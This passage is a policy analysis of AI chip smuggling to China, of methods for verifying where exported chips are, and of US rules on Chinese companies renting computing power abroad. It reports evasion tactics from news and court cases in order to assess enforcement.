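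The share of China's computing power that comes from smuggling is uncertain partly because nobody knows exactly how much China buys lawfully or makes itself. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from those sources by the end of 2025. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones makes the smuggled share about a third, with a range from roughly a fifth to more than half across the interval. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a quarter of the chips inside China were smuggled. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of the computing power China uses.

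Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who put diversion at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases" and called it a drop in the bucket. Court cases exclude any diversion that investigators have not found. How large the trade looks also depends on the comparison, since Epoch's figure of 660,000 is a third of China's computing power but only about 3 per cent of the world's.

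### Missing imports and missing exports

Customs records provide evidence independent of dealers, reporters and prosecutors. Economists have used mirror statistics, which compare exporters' records with importers', to find European goods that never officially arrived in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan.

Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei, who co-wrote the study of Hong Kong described earlier, used this method in 2004 to measure tax evasion in China. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong. China's figures fell short, and the gap was about 3 per cent larger for each additional percentage point of tax, which is hard to explain by careless record-keeping alone. The method has become known as "missing imports", after the title of their paper.

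With smuggled chips, the exports should be missing from trade records instead. A Malaysian trader has good reason to hide restricted servers from Malaysian customs, but the Chinese buyer can generally declare them openly at home.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro and Financial Times reports, the $3.2 billion difference would buy between 140,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of Epoch's estimate of all smuggling. That share would be plausible for one important route, but the gap could have innocent causes.

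Differences in valuation explain little of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's customs BOP gap is not a customs problem* notes that exporters usually report the value of goods at the port of departure, while importers add freight and insurance. For servers, freight and insurance are a small fraction of the price. Even if they added 10 per cent, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would rise only to $0.66 billion, whereas China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. A middleman's mark-up could widen the gap, but hardly by that much.

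Timing matters even less. Servers that leave Malaysia by air at the end of December may reach China in January, but a week's delay would shift only about 1 per cent of two years' trade into the next period.

Misclassification could explain more of the gap. Malaysia might record a shipment as computer parts while China records it as complete servers. An honest exporter could declare the machines as parts if they still needed assembly, but smugglers also falsely declare servers as parts. Malaysian officers who seized servers in June and October 2026 found them described as computer components or electrical parts. If misclassification caused the gap, Malaysia should have recorded far more exports of parts to China than China recorded as imports. Such a surplus would account for the missing servers, but it wouldn't show whether the exporters had made a mistake or lied.

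Country of origin is the most serious difficulty. Importing countries generally record where goods originated, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong, who sells it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia can correctly record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out that UN trade data treat Hong Kong as separate from the mainland, so chips crossing that border are counted as exports again. The server may also be an ordinary one that needs no American licence. However, people in the trade have told the Financial Times that smugglers use the same route, so tracing the missing exports to Hong Kong would not show that they were legal.

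The same rule can hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan, repacked in Malaysia and smuggled on to China should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, so it would add nothing to the Malaysian gap.

Malaysia received enough servers to fill the gap. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. At that rate, less than two months of deliveries would have covered the $3.2 billion. But many of the imported servers went into data centres in Malaysia.

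Juniewicz fairly calls the figures "consistent with" smuggling. They make it more likely that smugglers moved chips worth billions of dollars through Malaysia, but they do not identify any individual restricted chip. They are still the most independent support for a large total, because they come from two customs services. How much they overlap with the known cases is unclear. If any of Megaspeed's missing chips went from Malaysia to China, they may appear in both the customs gap and Epoch's list.

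### Records that name the chips

Shipment records and public contracts sometimes list the chip model. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched such records and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These chips were part of much larger contracts, and small companies without the usual credentials supplied them.

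Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the records for some of the most valuable shipments gave no figures for weight, freight or insurance and listed suspiciously round values. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, about two-thirds of the value of all 50 shipments. Vietnam has facilities that test chips, so sending chips there from Taiwan can have a lawful purpose, but testing doesn't explain as easily why they were then sent on to Hong Kong.

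The shipments are worth less than half a per cent of the Malaysian customs gap, and C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade. It could count only chips named in documents, and private companies, unlike universities, do not have to publish what they buy. Its search would also miss a server that a smuggler had relabelled as an adapter. The study is therefore good evidence that several routes were in use, but it cannot be used to estimate the total number of chips.

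### What is known about 2026

Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates stop at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China over several years, but it did not publish its method or the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divides the 1.5 gigawatts by the chips' rated power, which gives 1.5 million chips if they were all B200s and 2.1 million if they were all H200s. Those figures equal about 3.8 million and 2.1 million H100-equivalents respectively (an H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100), and both are above the top of Epoch's range.

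SemiAnalysis may instead have counted the power of whole servers. An eight-chip H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million such chips, excluding cooling. That number is within Epoch's range, but SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of another year. It could mean that smuggling continued on a large scale in 2026, that Epoch's figure for earlier years was too low, or neither.

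Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur's main airport on 15 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials suspect the same syndicate that was behind the 72 servers they found there in June. They link it to five smuggling attempts worth over $25 million in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, so the two large seizures make up nearly all of the value. The October servers were worth about $400,000 each and the June ones $180,000, which suggests the October machines were newer or more powerful. We can't tell from these seizures how many servers the syndicate got through.

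In October the Israeli security firm Lava detected 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through monitoring software that was visible from outside the network. Lava could not determine the chips' physical location. This technique finds only machines whose operators have left the software exposed, so a search across many networks would give a minimum number rather than an estimate of the total.

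A rack of 72 Blackwell chips also appeared in a Shanghai data centre. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte traced the rack's serial numbers to a sample unit it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits and an agreement barring resale to restricted destinations. The rack is not in Epoch's list, and it would have gone undetected if financing documents had not linked it to the Shanghai site.

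It is unclear whether the yearly volume rose or fell in 2026. Several large networks came under investigation, and the United States began to consider licences for some H200 sales, which could reduce demand for smuggled chips. But Nvidia's newest chips remained banned and were far ahead of what Chinese firms could buy legally. After the five-country licensing rule took effect on 19 November, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The pause would cut off new supplies to front companies there, but they could still send on servers they already had.

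## Can anyone verify where a chip is after it has been sold?

Nvidia can stop shipping servers to Malaysia, but its sales records do not show whether the servers already shipped there are still in the country. To find out, someone has to inspect the chips, ask the owner to send one back, or get a reply from the chips over a network.

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods they think officials could introduce within about a year. They use their own judgement to rate how hard each method is to evade, since nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

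| Method | What a pass shows | Who performs it | Main costs | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | The records agree that the chips were delivered | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Staff time, though software could do much of the reading | Low |
| Site visit | The sampled chips were there that day | BIS or an auditor | Travel, staff and access to the building | High |
| Live video | The sampled chips appeared to be there | BIS or an auditor, with help from the owner's staff | Secure cameras and staff time | Medium |
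| Random return request | The owner could produce a particular chip at short notice | BIS or an auditor picks the chip and the owner ships it | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies, plus spare chips | High |
| Delay check | A working chip was within a certain distance of a server | The chip maker runs the servers and BIS requests checks | Under $1 million for software, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | High |

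Avellar and Grunewald would use document tracing mainly to check direct sales by American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, because records from foreign resellers are hard to get. These checks would miss much of the trade in which smuggling happens.

Site visits are more informative, but inspectors have to do more than read serial numbers, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case showed. Avellar and Grunewald want them to check that the machines work and to look for signs that someone has moved the labels. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it.

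An auditor can inspect a building by video instead of travelling to it, either through fixed cameras, each in view of another, or by directing an employee who walks through with a camera. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off an old recording as live. But software can now generate convincing fake video in real time, which is one reason video inspection has the lower rating.

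Nuclear inspectors have used cameras in a similar way for decades, but their inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. This is less of a problem for chips, because a smuggler has to take them from a known supply, while Iraq could make nuclear material at a site inspectors didn't know about. An inspector can therefore discover missing chips at the declared site.

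### Private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors. These auditors could inspect sites, direct video checks and choose chips for return requests, then put their findings in a BIS database.

If exporters paid the auditors, BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors itself and revisiting a random sample of the sites they approve. If it revisited 5 per cent of sites, an auditor who had wrongly approved 20 would have a 64 per cent chance of having at least one of them revisited. The visit would have to come soon after the audit, before the buyer could bring in replacement chips.

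### Asking for a chip back

For a random return request, BIS would first need a register of chips and their owners. It would then pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

Removing a chip from a working server is a nuisance, but data centres already do it when chips fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year, and nine return requests would double that work. If a quarter of the chips had gone to China, the nine requests would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them, or a 37 per cent chance if only 5 per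 cent had gone.

A well-organised smuggler might have time to bring back one chip before the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours. That would be much harder if he had sold the chips to several Chinese companies, because he would have to find the right chip and persuade its new owner to take it out of a server. Embassy staff would also need to recognise a replica or a chip with a changed serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting the cost by starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

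### How a delay check works

A delay check measures how long a message takes to reach a chip and return. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

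If the message travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the chip's distance d from the landmark can be at most

d = v × t / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message between them would need at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back. If a sender in Singapore receives a correctly signed reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

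A smuggler can delay the reply, for example by sending it along a longer route, but that only makes the chip look further away. To make the chip look closer, he would have to speed up the reply, which cannot take less time than a signal needs to cover the distance. Even over a perfectly straight radio link, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, a signal would need about 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back.

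Someone hiding a chip's location can shorten its reply time by using faster equipment or a more direct route. Suppose ordinary internet traffic to and from Shenzhen makes the round trip in 40 milliseconds, and the verifier accepts any reply that takes less than 35. A chip in Shenzhen with a good private line might reply in 27 milliseconds and pass. The verifier therefore has to base the limit on the shortest possible round-trip time, not the usual one.

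A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not prove that it is in China, because the network may be congested. Landmarks close to the data centres reduce these false alarms, and they also matter for data centres near China. Taipei is about 250 kilometres from Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, so a chip in Fuzhou could in principle answer a landmark in Taipei in 2.5 milliseconds.

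### Keys, landmarks and power

A location check fails if somebody can copy a chip's secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. It also fails if somebody who controls a landmark falsifies its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near high-risk countries and a register of where each chip should be.

The chip also has to be switched on and connected to a network before it can reply. Even lawful buyers may leave servers in their boxes for months, as Jensen Huang told the Senate, while the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly needed only weeks. A delay check would have exposed their dummy servers only if the buyer had faced a deadline for connecting the machines, so regulators would need to set one for each chip's first reply.

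### A radio inside the chip package

A chip's reply time varies even when the chip is where its owner says it is, because the server's software, the network card and the internet add delays that change from one reply to the next. If the verifier sets the time limit high enough to accept the slowest of these replies, a smuggler with a faster connection can keep a chip farther away and still meet the limit. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) estimate in *5G CATS* that each spare millisecond allows about 100 kilometres of extra distance over fibre.

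One proposal would put a 5G mobile radio in the same package as the chip, so that the reply does not pass through software the owner controls. Each approved data centre would have its own 5G base station, run by a licensed carrier. In simulations, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the time limit was 2.6 milliseconds, enough to hide a relay of about 260 kilometres. The system rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres or more of fibre. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every relayed reply only at 2,000 kilometres or more.

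The chip could also stop working if it failed a check. Each successful check would permit it to run for a short time, and it would halt if that time ran out before it passed another. The limit would reject about one honest reply in a thousand, but a single failure would cause only a brief interruption. A chip with nine or more failures in 1,000 checks would come under suspicion. An honest chip would fail that often only about once in a million such sets of checks, provided its failures were independent of one another.

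The evidence so far comes only from simulations of one device on an otherwise idle network, although a real base station might serve thousands of chips. Rajaraman and colleagues have not yet simulated their defence against fake base stations. The extra precision would be useful in Taiwan but is hardly necessary for telling Singapore from Shenzhen. In the latter case, the greater advantage is that the chip would stop working if its owner disconnected the radio. But manufacturers would have to redesign their chip packages, so the system could not help with chips already in use.

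### What Nvidia's software can do

Researchers have built a basic version of the delay check for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which would time messages between chips and Nvidia's servers. This version would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the owner of the machines runs the software and can disable or remove it. This hardly matters to customers who want to track their own equipment, but it means the software is unlikely to catch smugglers.

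On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. They must use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A neocloud that removes the software now breaks Nvidia's terms, which gives Nvidia a reason to investigate. But Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

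Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B200s, 100,000 chips would provide only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but a front company could pose as an ordinary business buying servers for its own use.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require chip tracking. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report diversion or tampering. The bill would allow any verification technique that was "feasible and appropriate" when the law took effect.

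The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. This version seems to allow much weaker checks. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected that the required measures could include site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a signed statement, and smugglers have already signed false ones. The office estimated that BIS would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, so exporters and their customers would presumably do most of the checking.

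In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed adding a chip-security section to the annual defence bill, starting with a government assessment of possible techniques. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the Act cleared its last major obstacle before a vote when Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

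Senator Elizabeth Warren said the measure would have every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Eastland describes a looser requirement, which the Commerce Department could meet with either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If the department accepted the buyer's own list of chips, the law would add little, because smugglers already forge paperwork.

### Objections to tracking

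The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia has since required neoclouds to use its tracking tool, so it can hardly argue that tracking connected chips is impossible. The tool might still not work against an owner determined to falsify a chip's location.

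Companies may also object on privacy grounds, because they might not want Nvidia or the American government to know how many chips they have and where. A delay check reveals which chip replied, roughly where it is and that it is switched on. It does not need access to the customer's data or models, and Avellar and Grunewald class it as non-invasive. The privacy objection is stronger against Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors how the chips perform.

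Tracking could also create security holes. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip and cited American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that adding backdoors or a remote off switch would help hackers. A feature that only signs random numbers gives a hacker little to exploit, provided that the manufacturer keeps it separate from the rest of the chip. The 5G proposal is riskier because it can halt the chip, so an attack on the verifier or a long base station failure could shut down a lawful data centre.

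The industry's commercial worry is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) argues for keeping the chip measures out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Supporters reply that better tracking could allow looser controls and larger shipments to partner countries, an argument that also appears in the bill itself, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A Malaysian company that now has to wait for a licence might gladly accept tracking to get its servers sooner. But the supporters' argument depends on BIS offering faster approval, and some customers will distrust American tracking on any terms.

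It is harder to verify the location of chips that have already been sold. The H100 prototype suggests that manufacturers could add delay checks to some of them through a software update. Lawful owners might install it if they needed Nvidia's support or wanted to buy more chips, but the owner of a smuggled chip in China has no reason to. The update would still help investigators, because they could rule out each chip that replied from its proper location.

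A government with enough money and skill might eventually defeat any of these systems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that they should aim to make tampering evident instead of impossible, as nuclear inspectors do. That standard is more realistic, but somebody has to investigate the signs of tampering. If the system covered a million chips and 1 per cent stopped replying each month because of faults or maintenance, BIS would have to investigate 10,000 chips a month, or 1,000 for each of the ten new employees.

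## Does renting computing power abroad defeat a control on chips?

A chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass every location check, because it stays in the data centre where its owner says it is. Nobody has to smuggle it or lie to customs. The company sends in data, trains a model on the chip, and takes the model away.

### Why renting was mostly lawful

American export law covers hardware, software and technology sent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in January 2009 that rented computing power fell outside the rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy chips legally and rent them to a Shanghai firm that was not allowed to buy them.

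BIS discouraged some of this business in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency said that supplying chips to a data centre that would train AI models for Chinese companies was a red flag, because the models might serve military intelligence or help develop weapons of mass destruction. But a red flag only obliges the exporter to investigate, and most commercial tenants had an innocent explanation.

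According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads the 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China as covering deals in which a Chinese company is the real purchaser of the chips or uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. A Chinese company could still rent 4,000 of a data centre's 10,000 chips without a licence. But the reading is retroactive, so a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant would have needed a licence from the start. BIS wants companies that broke the rule, as it now reads it, to report themselves.

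### Suitcases and subsidiaries

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal described how one Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia. Four of its engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held training data for use on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The engineers planned to bring back several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

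They carried the data by hand because sending it over the internet would have taken too long. At one gigabit a second, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about 93 days to send. A finished 500-gigabyte model takes a little over an hour at that speed, so they could have sent it home over the internet.

The company had rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Nvidia and its sellers began to check customers more closely, the data centre asked the company to sign through a Malaysian company instead. It registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Renting was probably legal without this disguise, but the data centre had to worry that its suppliers might stop selling to it.

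In November 2025 the Journal reported a second arrangement. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with 2,304 chips in all, for about $100 million. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was to use them. The racks came from an American server company partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer on the Entity List.

Much larger Chinese companies were renting too. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres, mostly leased from non-Chinese owners. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, developers built large sites with Chinese technology companies as important tenants.

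### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Renting is even harder to measure than smuggling, because a lease creates no customs record and a private company does not have to disclose it. Estimates range from roughly 300,000 to one million H100-equivalents.

The higher figure comes from the ChinaTalk estimates discussed earlier. ChinaTalk put the computing power available to Chinese firms at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented chips. It estimated that 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a quarter of the computing power inside China, which implies a total there of about 1.8 million. That leaves about a million rented abroad, more than twice the smuggled amount. Because "a quarter" is rounded, the result could be off by 150,000 in either direction even if ChinaTalk's underlying figures were exact.

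Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's computing power points to a smaller number. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.86 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 660,000 of them smuggled. If R is the rented amount, the smuggled and rented share is

(660,000 + R) / (1,860,000 + R).

A share of 45 per cent implies about 320,000 rented chips, and a share of 50 per cent implies 540,000. The result also depends on the number of smuggled chips, which is uncertain. If that number is 290,000, the bottom of Epoch's range, a share of 50 per cent would imply about 900,000 rented chips.

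Electricity use offers a partial check. A million H100s would need about 1.25 gigawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company. Newer chips would do the same work with less power. But even a complete list of data centres and their power supplies would not show who rents the computing power.

### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers one within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The requirement covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. BIS will consider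 applications case by case, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The requirement formally applies to the chips, because BIS had long said that renting them out was not an export. To cover chips already abroad, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer within the country. A Thai data centre that installed its servers lawfully in 2025 may therefore need a licence to take on a large Chinese tenant in 2027. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Amazon does not need the separate licence for shipping chips to Malaysia, but it would still need permission to rent a large number of them there to a Chinese company.

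The limit is 12 million TPP and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can rent out up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence under this section. For the newer B200, the maximum is 333 chips, according to National Law Review. Indosat's 32 racks have about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the limit.

The limit applies to how much computing power Chinese customers can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. In a year, 757 H100s provide 6.6 million chip-hours. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, released in December 2024, in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates about as fast as an H100. A tenant could stay below the limit and do the same work in about five months. DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final training run, and a leading model in 2026 probably needs far more chip-hours.

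Data centres that were already renting a "significant" volume to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A slow decision by BIS could therefore force a lawful business to stop. A&O Shearman notes that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess.

Under one exemption, a data centre may provide any amount of computing power if the customer uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, as on shopping and social media sites. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate text, images, video or software. This exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. But a customer could use the same chips overnight to train a chatbot, and the data centre may not be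 able to tell without looking at the customer's software.

### Knowing the customer's customers

A company that sells chips to a data centre now has to find out who will rent them. It must be able to give BIS information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a tenant. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, that is one of the red flags that lead BIS to presume knowledge.

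If a data centre does not currently need a licence, the seller must also warn it that a later change of use may require one. According to WilmerHale, BIS can send a company a letter requiring a licence for particular goods or buyers, after which the company can no longer claim ignorance.

The presumption gives data centres a strong reason to answer the seller's questions, but BIS still has to find out whether the answers are true. A tenant can name a false parent company just as a front company can name a false end user, but the tenant has to keep up the deception for longer. A smuggler needs a convincing office only until the servers leave the warehouse, while a tenant stays in contact with the data centre, paying it every month and asking for help when something breaks.

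### Splitting, subletting and moving

A company that wants to rent more chips than section 744.24 allows can try the same methods as the smugglers described earlier, who split their cargo, hid behind intermediaries and moved to new routes.

A developer cannot avoid the limit by splitting an order between subsidiaries at a single data centre. The limit applies to all of the centre's Chinese customers combined, so ten tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed it. BIS also adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network and operate as one, so joining ten small sites into one training system would not avoid the limit either.

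But ten unlinked data centres could each rent 757 H100s to the same Chinese company. The company could use the 7,570 chips for separate jobs, such as testing small models or answering users' questions. Each data centre would know only about its own rental, and BIS would have to compare their customer records to find the total. Splitting rentals this way is harder at small sites because, under BIS's reading of the 2023 ban, a tenant can also rent no more than half of a data centre's capacity. At a site with 1,000 H100s, a Chinese company could rent only 500, though the new limit would allow 757.

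Section 744.24 covers access "to or for" a Chinese company, so renting through a reseller in Singapore doesn't avoid it. It also applies when the reseller keeps the chips and trains a model for the Chinese company. Holland & Knight quote a broader passage from the rule's preamble, which covers customers "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Read literally, that wording could apply to a Singaporean software firm that rents 2,000 chips and sells one AI model to a customer in Shanghai, though BIS may not intend this. The data centre would also have to know about the sale, and it usually has little reason to ask whom its customers sell to.

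BIS has also tried to deal with hidden ownership. According to the preamble, as quoted in National Law Review, the ownership checks should stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". The company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors would fail a check done honestly, because the data centre would have to ask who owned the company's offshore parent. If the parent's registered owner were a friend of the real owner, the check might not reveal this.

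Some companies move their headquarters out of China. The developers of Manus, an AI agent, moved theirs to Singapore in 2025. Such a company would no longer meet the headquarters test, but its founders or investors might still be in China. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks BIS intends control to count as well as ownership. BIS will have to decide how much influence amounts to control, and until then cautious data centre operators may turn such companies away.

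Moving to another host country is the least promising way around the rule. Smugglers can avoid the five-country licence requirement by shipping through a sixth country, but section 744.24 applies in Kazakhstan just as it does in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that it may put firms involved in evasion on the Entity List and downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate it.

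The United States is the one country where the rule doesn't apply. National Law Review explains that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so renting it to a Chinese company falls outside section 744.24. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. American investigators can at least demand records from Oracle directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report the training of very large models, but it had not adopted the proposal when President Biden left office.

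### What a landlord can do

A cloud provider keeps the chips it rents out and can monitor how customers use them. Its records show who opened each account, who pays, how many chips are running and when. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, so a provider can often recognise training without reading the customer's files, though it usually cannot tell what the model is for.

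What the provider can see also depends on the lease. A customer that rents a few chips by the hour uses the provider's software and leaves detailed logs. A large tenant may take over a whole hall and run the servers itself, and the provider may then see little more than how much electricity the tenant uses. Checking where customers log in from would not have exposed the four engineers either, because they were in Malaysia.

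A provider that finds a forbidden customer can cut it off within minutes. If every foreign data centre did this, Chinese companies would immediately lose all the computing power they rent abroad, while smuggled servers would keep working for years. This is the best argument for letting Chinese companies rent some chips instead of driving them to buy smuggled ones.

However, the tenant loses little if the provider ends the lease early. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, renting 2,000 H100s costs $96,000 a day. If the provider ends a 100-day lease after 60 days, the tenant has spent about $5.8 million, but it can keep the last saved version of its model and continue training elsewhere. A smuggler who lost 2,000 H100s would lose 250 servers, worth $70 million at the price in the Lui case. Renting therefore has a very low K in the break-even formula for smugglers.

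The United States can put pressure on an established data-centre provider more easily than on a front company, because the provider has much more to lose. It owns the building, the servers and a power connection, and it needs a continuing supply of Nvidia chips, which it could lose if BIS put it on the Entity List. The pressure is weaker if the provider already has all the chips it wants and a single Chinese tenant pays most of its costs.

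Renting abroad also suits some users better than others. An online retailer can train a shopping assistant in Johor without much risk. The Chinese military would probably not want to put secret data on machines that foreigners control, so a chip ban could still hinder military users while commercial developers rented what they needed. But a commercial developer can bring its finished model home and offer it to the military, and cutting off the lease afterwards would not recover the model.

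### The Remote Access Security Act

The law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the new rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. BIS could argue that the act also allows it to restrict how a buyer uses an American chip, as it has long done with goods that might go into weapons. A data centre operator could reply that the chip has not changed hands and that BIS is regulating a service.

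The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of this by adding remote access to the activities the government may control. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 and supporters would have to reintroduce it.

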